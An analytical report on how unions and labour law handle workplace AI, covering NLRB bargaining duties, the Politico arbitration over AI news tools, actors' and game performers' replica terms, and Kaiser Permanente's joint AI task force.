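In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save on labour costs. The replacements did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, and upheld an order to restore the jobs with back pay. A company that replaces its support staff with a vendor's software that answers the same questions has done something quite similar.

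Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its reach. He thought employers could make some decisions alone, including whether to "invest in labor-saving machinery". His opinion wasn't binding, but the Court drew on it in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). In that case, a cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the roughly 35 people who worked there. The Court weighed the likely benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business, and held that the company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its operations. The union had no control over the nursing home's fee, so talks would probably have achieved little. The Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether the same rule applied to automation.

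Later rulings have mostly depended on the employer's reason for its decision. An employer must bargain over a decision based on labour costs, but not over a change in the nature or direction of the business. This distinction gives clear answers about AI only in the simplest cases.

| Decision | Must the employer bargain over it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes over the support team's existing work to save wages | Probably | It resembles *Fibreboard* |
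| Software creates a product that no employee made before | Probably not | The business has changed direction |
| Software saves wages and also offers customers a new overnight service | Unclear | The employer has both motives |
| The company stops offering support at all | Probably not | It resembles *First National Maintenance* |

Most AI purchases probably belong in the third row. Companies rarely buy a tool only to cut wages, and the managers of one that did would have good reason to call the purchase innovation. An employer can also argue that it has to adopt AI because its competitors have, which makes the decision look like a matter of business survival.

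Older automation cases help unions a little. The NLRB twice held that printing businesses had to bargain before replacing union workers with machines, but both decisions came before 1981. In the one automation case decided since, a cinema chain said new technology had made the projectionists it laid off unnecessary. The technology had arrived years earlier, so a federal appeals court concluded that the real motive was labour costs. That motive would be harder to prove if an employer dismissed people in the same month it started using the software.

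One possible solution is to base the duty to bargain on what the AI did to jobs instead of why the employer bought it. If the AI led directly to layoffs, the employer would have to bargain unless it could show that labour costs played no part. A union could use this test much more easily, since it can see layoffs but not motives. Employers would also not have to negotiate over tools that only help existing staff. Like a layoff ban, though, the test might never apply to a company that cuts jobs by not replacing staff who leave.

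By the start of 2026, the NLRB had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. It had gone most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases, and it had a large backlog. Unions have also withdrawn some novel charges because they feared that President Trump's appointees would set a damaging precedent. The legal question may therefore stay open for some time, which benefits employers who want to act now.

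### Bargaining over the effects

An employer that can decide alone to adopt AI must still bargain over the effects "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", as the Supreme Court said in 1981. The union has little leverage by then, because the employer has already decided and may have signed a contract with the vendor.

The usual penalty for skipping effects bargaining is also small. The NLRB typically orders the employer to bargain late and to pay the affected workers for at least two weeks. The hypothetical support company from the last section dismisses 20 people who each cost $45,000 a year. Two weeks' pay for them comes to about $35,000, while the company saves $900,000 a year. A company that cared only about money might well pay the penalty, although the bill would grow if it then dragged out the talks.

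### Signing the right away

Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone. A union that accepts the clause can waive its right to bargain over those decisions while the contract runs. Older clauses seldom mention AI, so whether the employer must bargain over it often depends on how the NLRB reads their general wording.

Since December 2024 the Board has required a union's waiver of its right to bargain to be "clear and unmistakable". NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* says this restored a rule the Board had followed for more than 70 years, until 2019. The case, *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, was about cameras. According to the NLRB decision, the contract allowed the company to "implement changes in equipment", and the judge who first heard the case found that this phrase freed the company from bargaining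 over either the cameras or their effects. The same phrase could cover a great deal of AI. Under the restored standard, a union probably keeps its right to bargain unless the clause refers to AI or automation fairly directly.

The judge had applied the 2019 "contract coverage" test, which depends only on whether the ordinary meaning of the contract covers the employer's action. NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* notes that several appeals courts had rejected the stricter rule, including the court in Washington, D.C., which can review any of the Board's decisions. Employers can reasonably argue for the looser test that a union that accepted broad wording presumably got something in return, and shouldn't be able to renegotiate every time the employer relies on that wording. But a union that agreed to changes in "equipment" when the equipment was trucks can hardly have meant to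 include software that does its members' jobs.

The stricter rule may not last long. In August 2026 the Senate gave Republicans a 3–1 majority on the Board, which by tradition needs three votes to overturn a precedent. The law firm Taft, which advises employers, expects the Board to restore contract coverage. Its *A New NLRB Majority* estimates that changes to precedent will come case by case over 12 to 24 months, because the Board has to wait for a suitable dispute.

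The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, wants the change too. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) told regional offices that she would identify the precedents she wanted the Board to revisit. She has already asked for a return to contract coverage in a case against HPC Industrial Group, according to the law firm Benesch. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, but that precedent concerned discipline for workers' outbursts, not waivers (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). Existing precedents bind employers until the Board changes them, as the law firm Jackson Lewis reminded employers that month.

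There is also less guidance on AI. In a 2022 memo, then General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo urged the Board to restrict intrusive electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026) confirms that Cowen's withdrawals of her memos remain in effect.

A union negotiating now would be unwise to rely on the current standard, which may well change before its contract expires. A clause that explicitly requires the employer to give notice of AI and bargain over it is much safer, because the employer's general right to change equipment is unlikely to override a specific promise in the same contract.

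### Federal employees

A different law covers federal employees and gives them weaker rights over technology. An agency may choose whether to bargain over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work", but it must normally negotiate over arrangements for employees harmed by its decisions.

In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended collective bargaining for many federal workers on the ground that their agencies' work concerned national security. He added more agencies in August. Unions put the number of workers affected at about one million. The administration argued that union contracts could obstruct agencies with security duties, but the order covered many people whose jobs have little obvious connection to security, including nurses at veterans' hospitals. Several agencies then cancelled their union contracts, along with any AI clauses in them, and unions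 challenged the orders in court.

### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists ratified their first union contract in 2024. They belong to the PEN Guild, a local unit of the NewsGuild that also covers Politico's sister publication E&E News. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that "materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs". When Politico or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", which includes collecting and organising information, that use must meet the outlet's ethical standards and "involve human oversight". The union relied on this text as part of the contract, and the arbitrator agreed, although MediaPost's *AI Fail* calls it Politico's AI policy.

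Live Summaries, one of the two products in dispute, produced running coverage of the Democratic convention in August 2024 and later of the vice-presidential debate. Politico placed it near the top of the home page. One summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide forbids. The union complained that management removed such errors without publishing the usual corrections (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). The union says no human edited the summaries, while MediaPost describes the tool as under editorial control but updating so fast that editors could barely keep up.

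The second product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with a company called CapitolAI for its premium subscribers, who could ask a policy question and receive a report of about 500 words that drew on Politico's archive and cited its journalists' articles. Staff tested it by asking what two invented groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying for. The tool answered that the weavers were concerned about data privacy and the plumbers supported a tax break on tips. Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, also reports that an early version seemed not to account for the Supreme Court's overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, a story Politico had broken.

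Politico told Tani that subscribers had requested a customisable summary more than any other feature and were "thrilled" with the test version of Report Builder. It said the tool was still "a work in progress". Its managers compared the tool to a search engine for existing articles and said it would not replace journalists. Its product team corrected some of the errors that staff found.

At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, management argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report Builder. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, takes this testimony from Nieman Lab, a journalism publication that obtained the transcript. Schatz accepted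 that he wouldn't publish some of the reports as articles, but said they weren't articles.

This defence has some merit. The oversight rule mentions newsgathering, and a tool that summarises finished articles for customers arguably gathers no news. But the rule also covers organising information, which is more or less what Report Builder did. The argument about review was weaker, because the company cited the lack of human oversight as a reason why none was needed.

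The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI clearly won on speed but, "as used in these instances", could not yet match people for accuracy. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him as calling some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

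Most public accounts of the award come from the union, but management has confirmed the result. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints a message to staff in which Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would follow through on it. They also said that technology companies were competing directly for Politico's readers and that "we must adapt quickly".

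The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and never to revive Live Summaries. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the first grievances to August 2024, about 21 months before the settlement. Those grievances must have concerned Live Summaries, because Report Builder did not launch until March 2025. Report Builder seems to have stayed available for most or all of the 14 months between its launch and the settlement, including nearly six months after the arbitrator found a breach.

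### How far the ruling reaches

The journalists would probably have done much worse without their clause. No one had lost a job, and Report Builder was a new product for paying customers, so Politico could have called it a change in the direction of the business. Under *First National Maintenance*, the company might not have had to bargain over the decision.

The ruling does little for unions that have no such clause. An arbitrator interprets one contract, and other arbitrators don't have to follow the decision, though they may find it persuasive if the contract before them has similar wording. The arbitrator also didn't ban the tools. The company dropped them because the union negotiated effectively after winning. A company with more money at stake might have given 60 days' notice, bargained to a deadlock and relaunched them.

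His view of AI's accuracy may also become outdated quickly, since it rested on two products from 2024 and 2025. A much more accurate report generator might meet Politico's ethical standards, but it would still need human oversight if the rule applied, and Politico would still have to give notice if the tool materially changed journalists' work. The procedural parts of the clause should therefore stay relevant longer than any finding about quality.

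The ruling didn't protect the number of jobs either. The union said the unit had over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the settlement. It gave no reason for the difference, which may have nothing to do with AI. But a notice clause would not have prevented a fall of that size.

### Disputes elsewhere

Unlike the Politico dispute, the one over McClatchy's tool for repackaging articles depends on what the NewsGuild can win in its contract campaign. McClatchy has an arguable case under federal law that versions for new audiences are new products. The union could answer that editors have always rewritten stories for different readers, so the software does existing work more cheaply.

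In Canada, employers in federally regulated industries such as banking and telecommunications must give a union at least 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the federal labour board for permission to bargain, even during a contract. Ontario's labour law has no equivalent. This helps to explain why the province's public-sector unions made AI proposals in bargaining in 2026, and it makes the resistance they met matter more than it would in a bank.

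French law gives workers a right to consultation whether or not a union has negotiated one. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools and pay its works council €5,000 in provisional damages, because the company had begun using the tools before the council had given its opinion. The company said it was only running a pilot, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools, so the company had in effect begun to introduce them. The court could act quickly because it didn't have to decide whether the tools were any good or would lead to job losses. Once the council had given its opinion, however, the company could go ahead even if that opinion was negative, whereas a German works council can block some monitoring technology.

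In Australia, a union saved jobs without winning a tribunal ruling. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were not redundant, and let the employees choose whether to stay.

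The union won largely because the bank had misjudged its workload. If the bot had taken over the calls, the same complaint might have won only a delay or better redundancy terms. The case is still good evidence for consulting workers before layoffs, because call staff could have told the bank that its figures were wrong.

### What makes a right enforceable

A notice clause doesn't help a union if its wording doesn't cover what the employer did. Arbitrators may read these clauses literally, as one did in a dispute at the transport company Transdev that did not involve AI. The contract required the company to send the union president bulletins or memoranda about new policies or procedures ten days before they took effect. Transdev created a new supervisory job without notice, and the arbitrator found no breach because a job is neither a policy nor a procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor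 Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025). A union with similar wording could easily lose a case about an AI feature that a manager had switched on in existing software. Politico's clause was better because it explicitly mentioned AI tools and applied if they "could" lead to layoffs, so the union did not have to wait until layoffs happened.

When an employer refuses to bargain, the NLRB can order it to do so, but under a 1970 precedent, *Ex-Cell-O*, the Board doesn't compensate workers for what they might have won by bargaining. Morgan Lewis reports that Carey has said she will not ask the Board to revisit that precedent. The Board can also order an employer to undo a change it made unlawfully, as it did in *Fibreboard*, but the order may come years later, when the old jobs and systems no longer exist.

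A contract can do better by stating the remedy in advance. For example, it could require the employer to switch off a tool until the notice period has run, or to pay a fixed sum for each week of unauthorised use. Employers will resist such terms, partly because a disagreement over whether an update is "material" could interrupt a service that customers rely on. A quick hearing before a standing arbitrator would reduce that risk for both sides.

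The NLRB's lawyers prosecute charges at public expense, but the general counsel can decline a case, and the union generally can't appeal that refusal. In arbitration the union controls its case, but it usually pays its lawyers and half the arbitrator's fee. The PEN Guild had the general counsel of a local with more than 3,000 members to argue its case. The seven booksellers at Solid State Books would have to rely on their parent union, which might reasonably hesitate to spend thousands of dollars on a dispute over one person's hours.

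Gathering evidence can be the largest expense. Politico's journalists got some of theirs almost for free by typing questions about imaginary lobby groups into a product available to subscribers. Workers can't test a scheduling or scoring system this way if only managers can use it, so their union may need the vendor's documents and an expert to explain them before it can tell whether the employer has broken the contract.

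## What have writers, actors and game performers won?

Since 2023, unions in film, television and games have won fairly strong rules for cases where an employer copies a particular performer. They have won much less over the training of AI models on members' past work and over generated characters that resemble nobody in particular. Performers' unions have also had to bargain for information, as well as for consent and pay, because a voice actor usually cannot count the lines a company has generated in her voice, whereas Politico's journalists could test a suspect tool by typing questions into it.

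### The 2023 agreements in film and television

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended a 148-day strike in September 2023 with a three-year agreement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Under it, AI is not a writer, and its output does not count as source material. A studio therefore can't have software draft a script and then pay a person the lower rewrite rate to fix it. The studio must also tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it can't make them use AI tools. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, so the headline of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, which reprinted the guild's summary, is an overstatement.

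The actors' agreement that November focused on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. It required studios to get a performer's consent before using a replica in new scenes, and generally to pay for the days the performer would have worked. The rule was much weaker for synthetic performers, which are generated characters that look human but aren't recognisable as any real person. A studio that wanted to use one only had to notify the union and bargain.

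Neither agreement settled whether studios could train AI models on members' work. The WGA reserved the right to argue that such training broke the contract or the law, and the studios made no concessions on the issue. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so an individual writer can rarely stop a studio from licensing them.

### Why game performers struck for almost a year

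Video game actors work under a separate contract with companies such as Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney. Talks on a new contract began in October 2022. The two sides eventually settled 24 of 25 proposals, Anime News Network reports, but performers still went on strike in July 2024. AI was the biggest point of disagreement, according to Kotaku, because game actors are paid by the session, and a model trained on a few sessions could replace the rest.

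SAG-AFTRA was willing to allow AI voices in games. In January 2024 it had signed an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, on terms that included informed consent. The dispute was mainly about which performances the AI protections would cover.

Film actors are usually recognisable, but game actors may play non-human characters or supply only a character's movements. SAG-AFTRA (2025) set out both sides' proposals in March 2025. The employers wanted to cover only digital replicas "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. The union wanted to identify performers from business records, such as the actor's contract for the role, because its members mostly play characters who don't look or sound like them. The union also reported that the employers did not regard movement work as "performance".

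The employers had practical reasons for a narrow definition. Studios have long used computers to blend and adjust recorded movement, and both sides agreed to exempt this routine processing. The employers also said they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and scripted scenes. A company that can't tell whose movement it has used would struggle to pay that performer for it. The union replied that this was a reason to pay movement performers more upfront, and asked for five times the union minimum rate for each session the company didn't track.

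The employers moved furthest on old recordings. In March they offered protection only for work recorded after ratification, which would have left years of existing audio unprotected. SAG-AFTRA's own *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows that by May they had agreed to cover anything recorded under the games contract, regardless of date.

The two sides also disagreed over the use of performers' replicas during strikes. The employers' March proposal would have let companies keep using replicas in games that the strike didn't cover. A later version would have let performers suspend their consent only if they repaid part of their fee.

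### What the 2025 games contract contains

Members ratified the contract in July 2025 with 95.04% in favour, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). It raised pay by 15.17% immediately and by 3% in each of the next three Novembers. The immediate rise equals the screen actors' 2023 rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% compounded, so game performers belatedly caught up with film in one step.

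Companies now need a performer's written consent for a replica, with a reasonably specific description of how it will be used. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* notes that companies generally can't obtain consent for future games when they first hire someone. This matters because actors who badly want a job may agree to terms they would otherwise refuse.

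Performers gave up a good deal in return:

- The union accepted the "objectively identifiable" test. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) points out that the contract doesn't clearly define it.
- Visual replicas count only in scripted cinematic content, so most movement during play falls outside the replica rules.
- Companies can use a replica without consent in pre-production material, such as temporary dialogue, for a franchise that has already hired the performer.
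- If a company builds a replica from work outside the games contract, such as a podcast interview, the two sides negotiate the fee freely with no minimum, except when the replica generates speech during play.
- The union had wanted a list of every character made with generative AI, so that it could measure lost work. That demand was gone from its own proposal by May.

Movement performers did worst. The employers' last offer to them, which SAG-AFTRA published as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), was an extra 125% of scale per session if the company reused their work in its other games. The union had asked for four times as much and called the offer a buyout in perpetuity.

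SAG-AFTRA did resist one buyout, under which employers would have paid six times scale for three years of unlimited use of a replica. The union argued that companies would offer this only to actors they would otherwise have hired for more than six sessions, so almost nobody would gain, and leads who work 40 or 70 sessions on a game would lose heavily. The employers appear to have dropped the idea from their final offer.

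### How the terms work for one voice actor

A hypothetical actor has recorded the part of a ship's captain under the games contract, and the company wants her digital replica to speak 7,500 words of new dialogue. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 examples imply that scale, the union minimum, was about $1,000 a session, though it has since risen.

The company must first get her signature on a separate consent form. The form must state what the replica will do, whether she is reprising a role, whether the script includes profanity, slurs or sexual or violent content, and whether the replica will generate speech while people play.

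The company owes one session fee for every 300 lines or part of 300. A line averages ten words, so 7,500 words make 750 lines, and the company owes three fees, or $3,000. The actor doesn't have to go to a studio and can take other work that week. The company saves on studio time and scheduling but not on the minimum fee, so it has much less reason to prefer the replica.

Within 90 days of the game's release, the company must report which character used her replica and how it calculated her pay. If the report shows 12,000 words, she is owed a fourth fee. She has to rely on the company's count. The union had originally asked for a copy of the lines, which would have let her check it. If she and the company disagree, the union can take the claim to arbitration, but both sides' proposals limited the remedy to money. The arbitrator could award her the missing $1,000 but couldn't order the company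 to remove her voice from the game.

If the captain can chat with players in real time, the minimum is 7.5 times scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. That comes to $7,500, which is more than the performer would earn by the line until the captain has spoken 2,100 lines. A popular game could pass that number within minutes of its launch. The union had wanted at least five times scale every year, with fresh consent every five years. Over a ten-year game, that minimum would have come to $50,000. Instead, she gets one payment and her consent doesn't expire, although a star could negotiate more than the minimum.

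For a sequel, a game company would usually need a performer's new consent and would have to pay her again. During a strike, it would have to stop generating new lines with her digital replica. Under the final offer, however, it could keep any lines it had already made, and a character already built into a released game could keep talking.

### What changed in 2026

Neither the writers nor the screen actors went on strike in 2026. The actors' chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios "came to the table with a different perspective", according to AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). Both unions accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three.

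The writers gained little on AI. Their agreement (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a generative AI system and, on request, to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The duty applies only if the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own private model on the same scripts doesn't have to give this notice, although the guild can still ask about AI at its twice-yearly meetings with each company.

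The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that the deal made licensing only slightly more onerous. That seems right, but the guild also needed to shore up its troubled health fund. The WGA estimates that the companies will put in $280 million of new money over the contract. Writers accepted a first-year rise of only 1.5% in most minimum rates, so they probably had little leverage left to win more on AI.

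The actors asked for more, and mainly targeted synthetic performers after the production company Particle6 introduced an AI "actress" called Tilly Norwood in 2025. Duke University's overview of AI in film cites the investor Kevin O'Leary, who argued that AI extras could save millions of dollars. SAG-AFTRA responded with the "Tilly tax", a charge on synthetic performers that Fortune (2026) describes as part of the union's campaign to limit them. The charge was meant to cancel out the savings, so that studios would have no financial reason to replace people.

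The union didn't win an automatic charge for using synthetic performers. The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declared that they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that this value may be judged against that of a digital replica, so a studio may have to show why it couldn't have used a copy of a real, paid actor. Notice and bargaining now follow a strict timetable. If a studio breaks these promises, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned, which could work like a Tilly tax on studios found in breach.

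Nobody has defined "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes, and this is the provision's weak point. A studio might argue that a synthetic performer added value by saving $2 million that the studio then spent on better effects. The union would answer that the value has to come from the synthetic performer itself. The union's reading is better, though the studio's argument isn't absurd.

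The rest of the actors' agreement mostly closes loopholes. A replica made from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. Producers could already alter a performance without further consent if they kept to what was "scripted", but "scripted" now refers only to a script the actor had received by the time of the scene. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the transfer and the buyer accepts the same rules.

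| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a writer | Not allowed; no writer has to use AI | Unchanged |
| Licensing work to train AI | No duty to tell the unions | Notice and discussion of some paid licences, for writers and actors |
| Replicas the studio didn't create itself | Consent, with freely negotiated pay | Minimum of a day's pay, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would get them |
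| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", a timetable and larger damages |

Most other film crafts, such as camera crews and editors, did not bargain in 2026, because the agreement their union, IATSE, reached in 2024 runs until July 2027. That agreement bars employers from making people write AI prompts if doing so would displace covered colleagues, and Titmouse's contract has a similar rule.

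### British performers and the scanner

In December 2025 the British performers' union, Equity, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set. Turnout was 75%, and about 99% of those who voted said they would refuse. Equity was negotiating with Pact, the producers' trade body, for AI protections in its agreements. The ballot was only indicative, so Equity would have needed a formal vote before it could lawfully call on members to refuse.

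Refusing to be scanned has a big advantage over relying on a contract clause because nobody has to discover a breach afterwards. Performers also give up much less than they would in a full strike. But refusal will probably become less effective as the technology improves. Studios can now build a replica without a scan, which is why the American actors needed their clause on ordinary footage. The 2026 American agreement requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for a scan, but the producer doesn't have to volunteer it.

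### What can be seen of the effects

There seems to be no public count of claims or payments under the replica terms. SAG-AFTRA said in 2025 that it settles millions of dollars of claims a year, but that figure covers all its contracts and every kind of claim. The games contract makes counting harder. The union had asked for usage reports to go to both the union and the performer, but the employers' final offer promised them only to the performer. Many games also take years to make, so few games begun since the terms took effect in autumn 2025 will have reached the reporting stage. Discussions of training licences are confidential.

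Public employment figures are hard to interpret. Film and video production jobs in Los Angeles are down 30% from their peak in late 2022, according to Quartz. That peak came before any of the AI terms existed, at the end of a boom in which streaming services commissioned more than they could afford. The services then cut back, the 2023 strikes stopped production for months, and producers moved work to places with better tax incentives. A film that moves from Los Angeles to London lowers the local figure even if it employs just as many people. The agreements also bind all the major studios, so there is no comparable group of studios without the AI terms. Job losses in games are also hard to interpret. Companies cut thousands of jobs after the pandemic boom, but mostly among developers, who bargain separately from performers if they have a union, as developers at ZeniMax do.

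### Consent does not prevent substitution

The main criticism of these agreements is that they regulate how employers use AI without stopping them from using it instead of people. A dispute over the game *Fortnite* shows that getting consent from the person whose voice is copied doesn't protect other actors who might otherwise have got the job. In May 2025 the game introduced an AI version of Darth Vader's voice, with the consent of the late James Earl Jones's family. SAG-AFTRA still filed a charge with the NLRB, because other actors had earned money by imitating Jones in games and the company had not bargained over replacing them.

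Synthetic characters make the same problem worse because there is no performer to ask for consent or to pay. The games contract acknowledges that they could affect employment but doesn't limit their use. Davis+Gilbert expects more producers to use AI to save money, particularly through replicas, whose rates are negotiable. FeedBagel's news summary *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* reports that some actors regard anything short of a ban on synthetic performers as a failure.

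The unions reply that enforceable rules now are better than a ban they might never win. Crabtree-Ireland told a union summit in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the games negotiating committee, told Reuters that the aim was a baseline for ethical use, according to TRT World. This argument is convincing for the replica terms, which make copying a performer cost about as much as hiring one at the minimum rate. It is less convincing for synthetics in games, where the union failed to get even a list of them. In film, much depends on how the first arbitrator interprets "significant additional value", because the actors' next chance to renegotiate those words is in 2030.

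## Can managers and workers decide on AI together?

Notice clauses, layoff bans and replica fees mostly apply after an employer has chosen an AI tool, but some workers also have a role in choosing the tool. Unions at Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider, negotiated an advisory role. German law lets works councils delay some AI systems until management reaches an agreement with them or a conciliation board decides.

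### The talks at Kaiser

Kaiser is a not-for-profit health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics and employs more than 240,000 people. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. Kaiser and its unions formed a partnership in 1997 after years of worsening disputes. One of its first results was an agreement, still in force, that protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. The Alliance therefore entered the 2025 AI talks with a protection that most unions are still trying to win.

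Kochan, Kelly and Minster watched the talks and give the fullest account of them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in all. That is over 5,000 person-hours, which a small employer could hardly match.

The group used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something and the two look for an arrangement that addresses both sets of reasons. In ordinary bargaining, each side states a position, such as "no AI in performance reviews", and makes concessions slowly. A nurse who takes that position may mainly fear punishment based on data she can't see. If so, access to the data might satisfy her, and the manager could keep the software.

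Interest-based bargaining worked up to a point. Union members' stories about earlier tools that had added paperwork sometimes surprised the managers, few of whom worked in clinical operations. But some managers privately saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees and didn't say so in the discussions. Few of the people who choose Kaiser's technology took part. The method can achieve little when participants don't state their interests or decision-makers are absent.

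Kochan and colleagues conclude that traditional bargaining could not have produced the agreement, but observing one negotiation can't establish that. Kochan had also helped shape the process by briefing both sides beforehand and suggesting the special subgroup, the bargaining method and a four-stage framework for involving workers. The researchers then switched to observing. They could not attend management's private meetings, and they let both sides comment on a draft. They write openly about the agreement's weaknesses, and their study is still the best evidence on how the parties reached it. It contains no results on jobs, working conditions or patient care.

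### What counts as early involvement

Both sides said they wanted to involve workers early but disagreed about what "early" meant. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defines the problem a tool is supposed to solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, by which time Kaiser might already have chosen a product.

Workers can influence more of the decision if managers consult them early. Suppose nurses at Kaiser spend too long on their notes. If managers consult them at the first stage, the nurses might explain that they enter the same information on three forms, and Kaiser might not need AI. The nurses can discuss little more than training and the launch date if managers wait until implementation planning.

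Managers objected that purchases can involve confidential information, that different parts of Kaiser buy their own technology, and that union representatives have limited time to study unfamiliar systems. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start all over the organisation. This is a fair objection to the wording, since it is hard to say when an idea began. The parties could have tied the promise to an event that is easier to date, such as the start of a pilot or the signing of a vendor contract.

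The unions also repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools Kaiser already uses. Managers replied that this might not be feasible. That may well be true for such a decentralised organisation, but a company that can't list its AI tools will also have trouble telling a union about new ones.

Under the final text, employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem, so management can wait until after that stage to involve employees. The parties reached a similar compromise on whether staff could override an AI recommendation. Managers argued that licensed clinicians already make the legal decision and answer for it, while the unions wanted to protect the judgement of unlicensed staff too. The agreement provides for human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

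### What the agreement gives workers

The agreement creates a national task force with five members from labour and five from management. It covers AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. Its first objective is to "share information about planned innovation, technology, and artificial intelligence rollouts", according to the copy published by UNAC/UHCP (2026), one of the Alliance's unions. Members can also raise concerns about AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline.

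The task force can make recommendations but has no veto, and Kaiser does not have to follow what it recommends. Its membership is split evenly between management and labor, but the text sets no voting rule, so the five managers could presumably block a recommendation. The unions keep their existing local rights to notice and bargaining, which are enforceable.

The other half of the plan relies on Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams. In each team, front-line staff and managers from one department, often with doctors, meet regularly to improve how they work. Under the agreement, the teams will receive training in innovation and look for problems that AI might solve. Kaiser will also improve the database that tracks their projects, so that a team in Oregon can see what a team in Georgia has tried.

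These teams may matter more to most employees than the task force. A department that asks for help with duplicate data entry is likely to get a more useful tool than one that receives whatever a vendor sold to head office. But the teams already have other work, and the agreement doesn't settle which body will sort through their ideas. The negotiators considered using regional partnership councils but worried that these were already overloaded. If no one reads the suggestions and finds money for the good ones, staff will probably stop sending them.

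Kaiser's firmest duty concerns AI tools that monitor performance. UFCW Local 324 (2025), another Alliance union, told members that Kaiser "must now notify unions" about new ones. The agreement does require this, but "per local practice", and disputes fall under each local contract. A local union can probably enforce the promise if its contract has a good notice clause, but may have gained little if the clause is weak.

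### The strike over pay

The two sides settled their AI terms in August 2025 but could not agree on pay. Even the AI talks took place alongside some public pressure. *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a rally by hundreds of employees in Honolulu that month.

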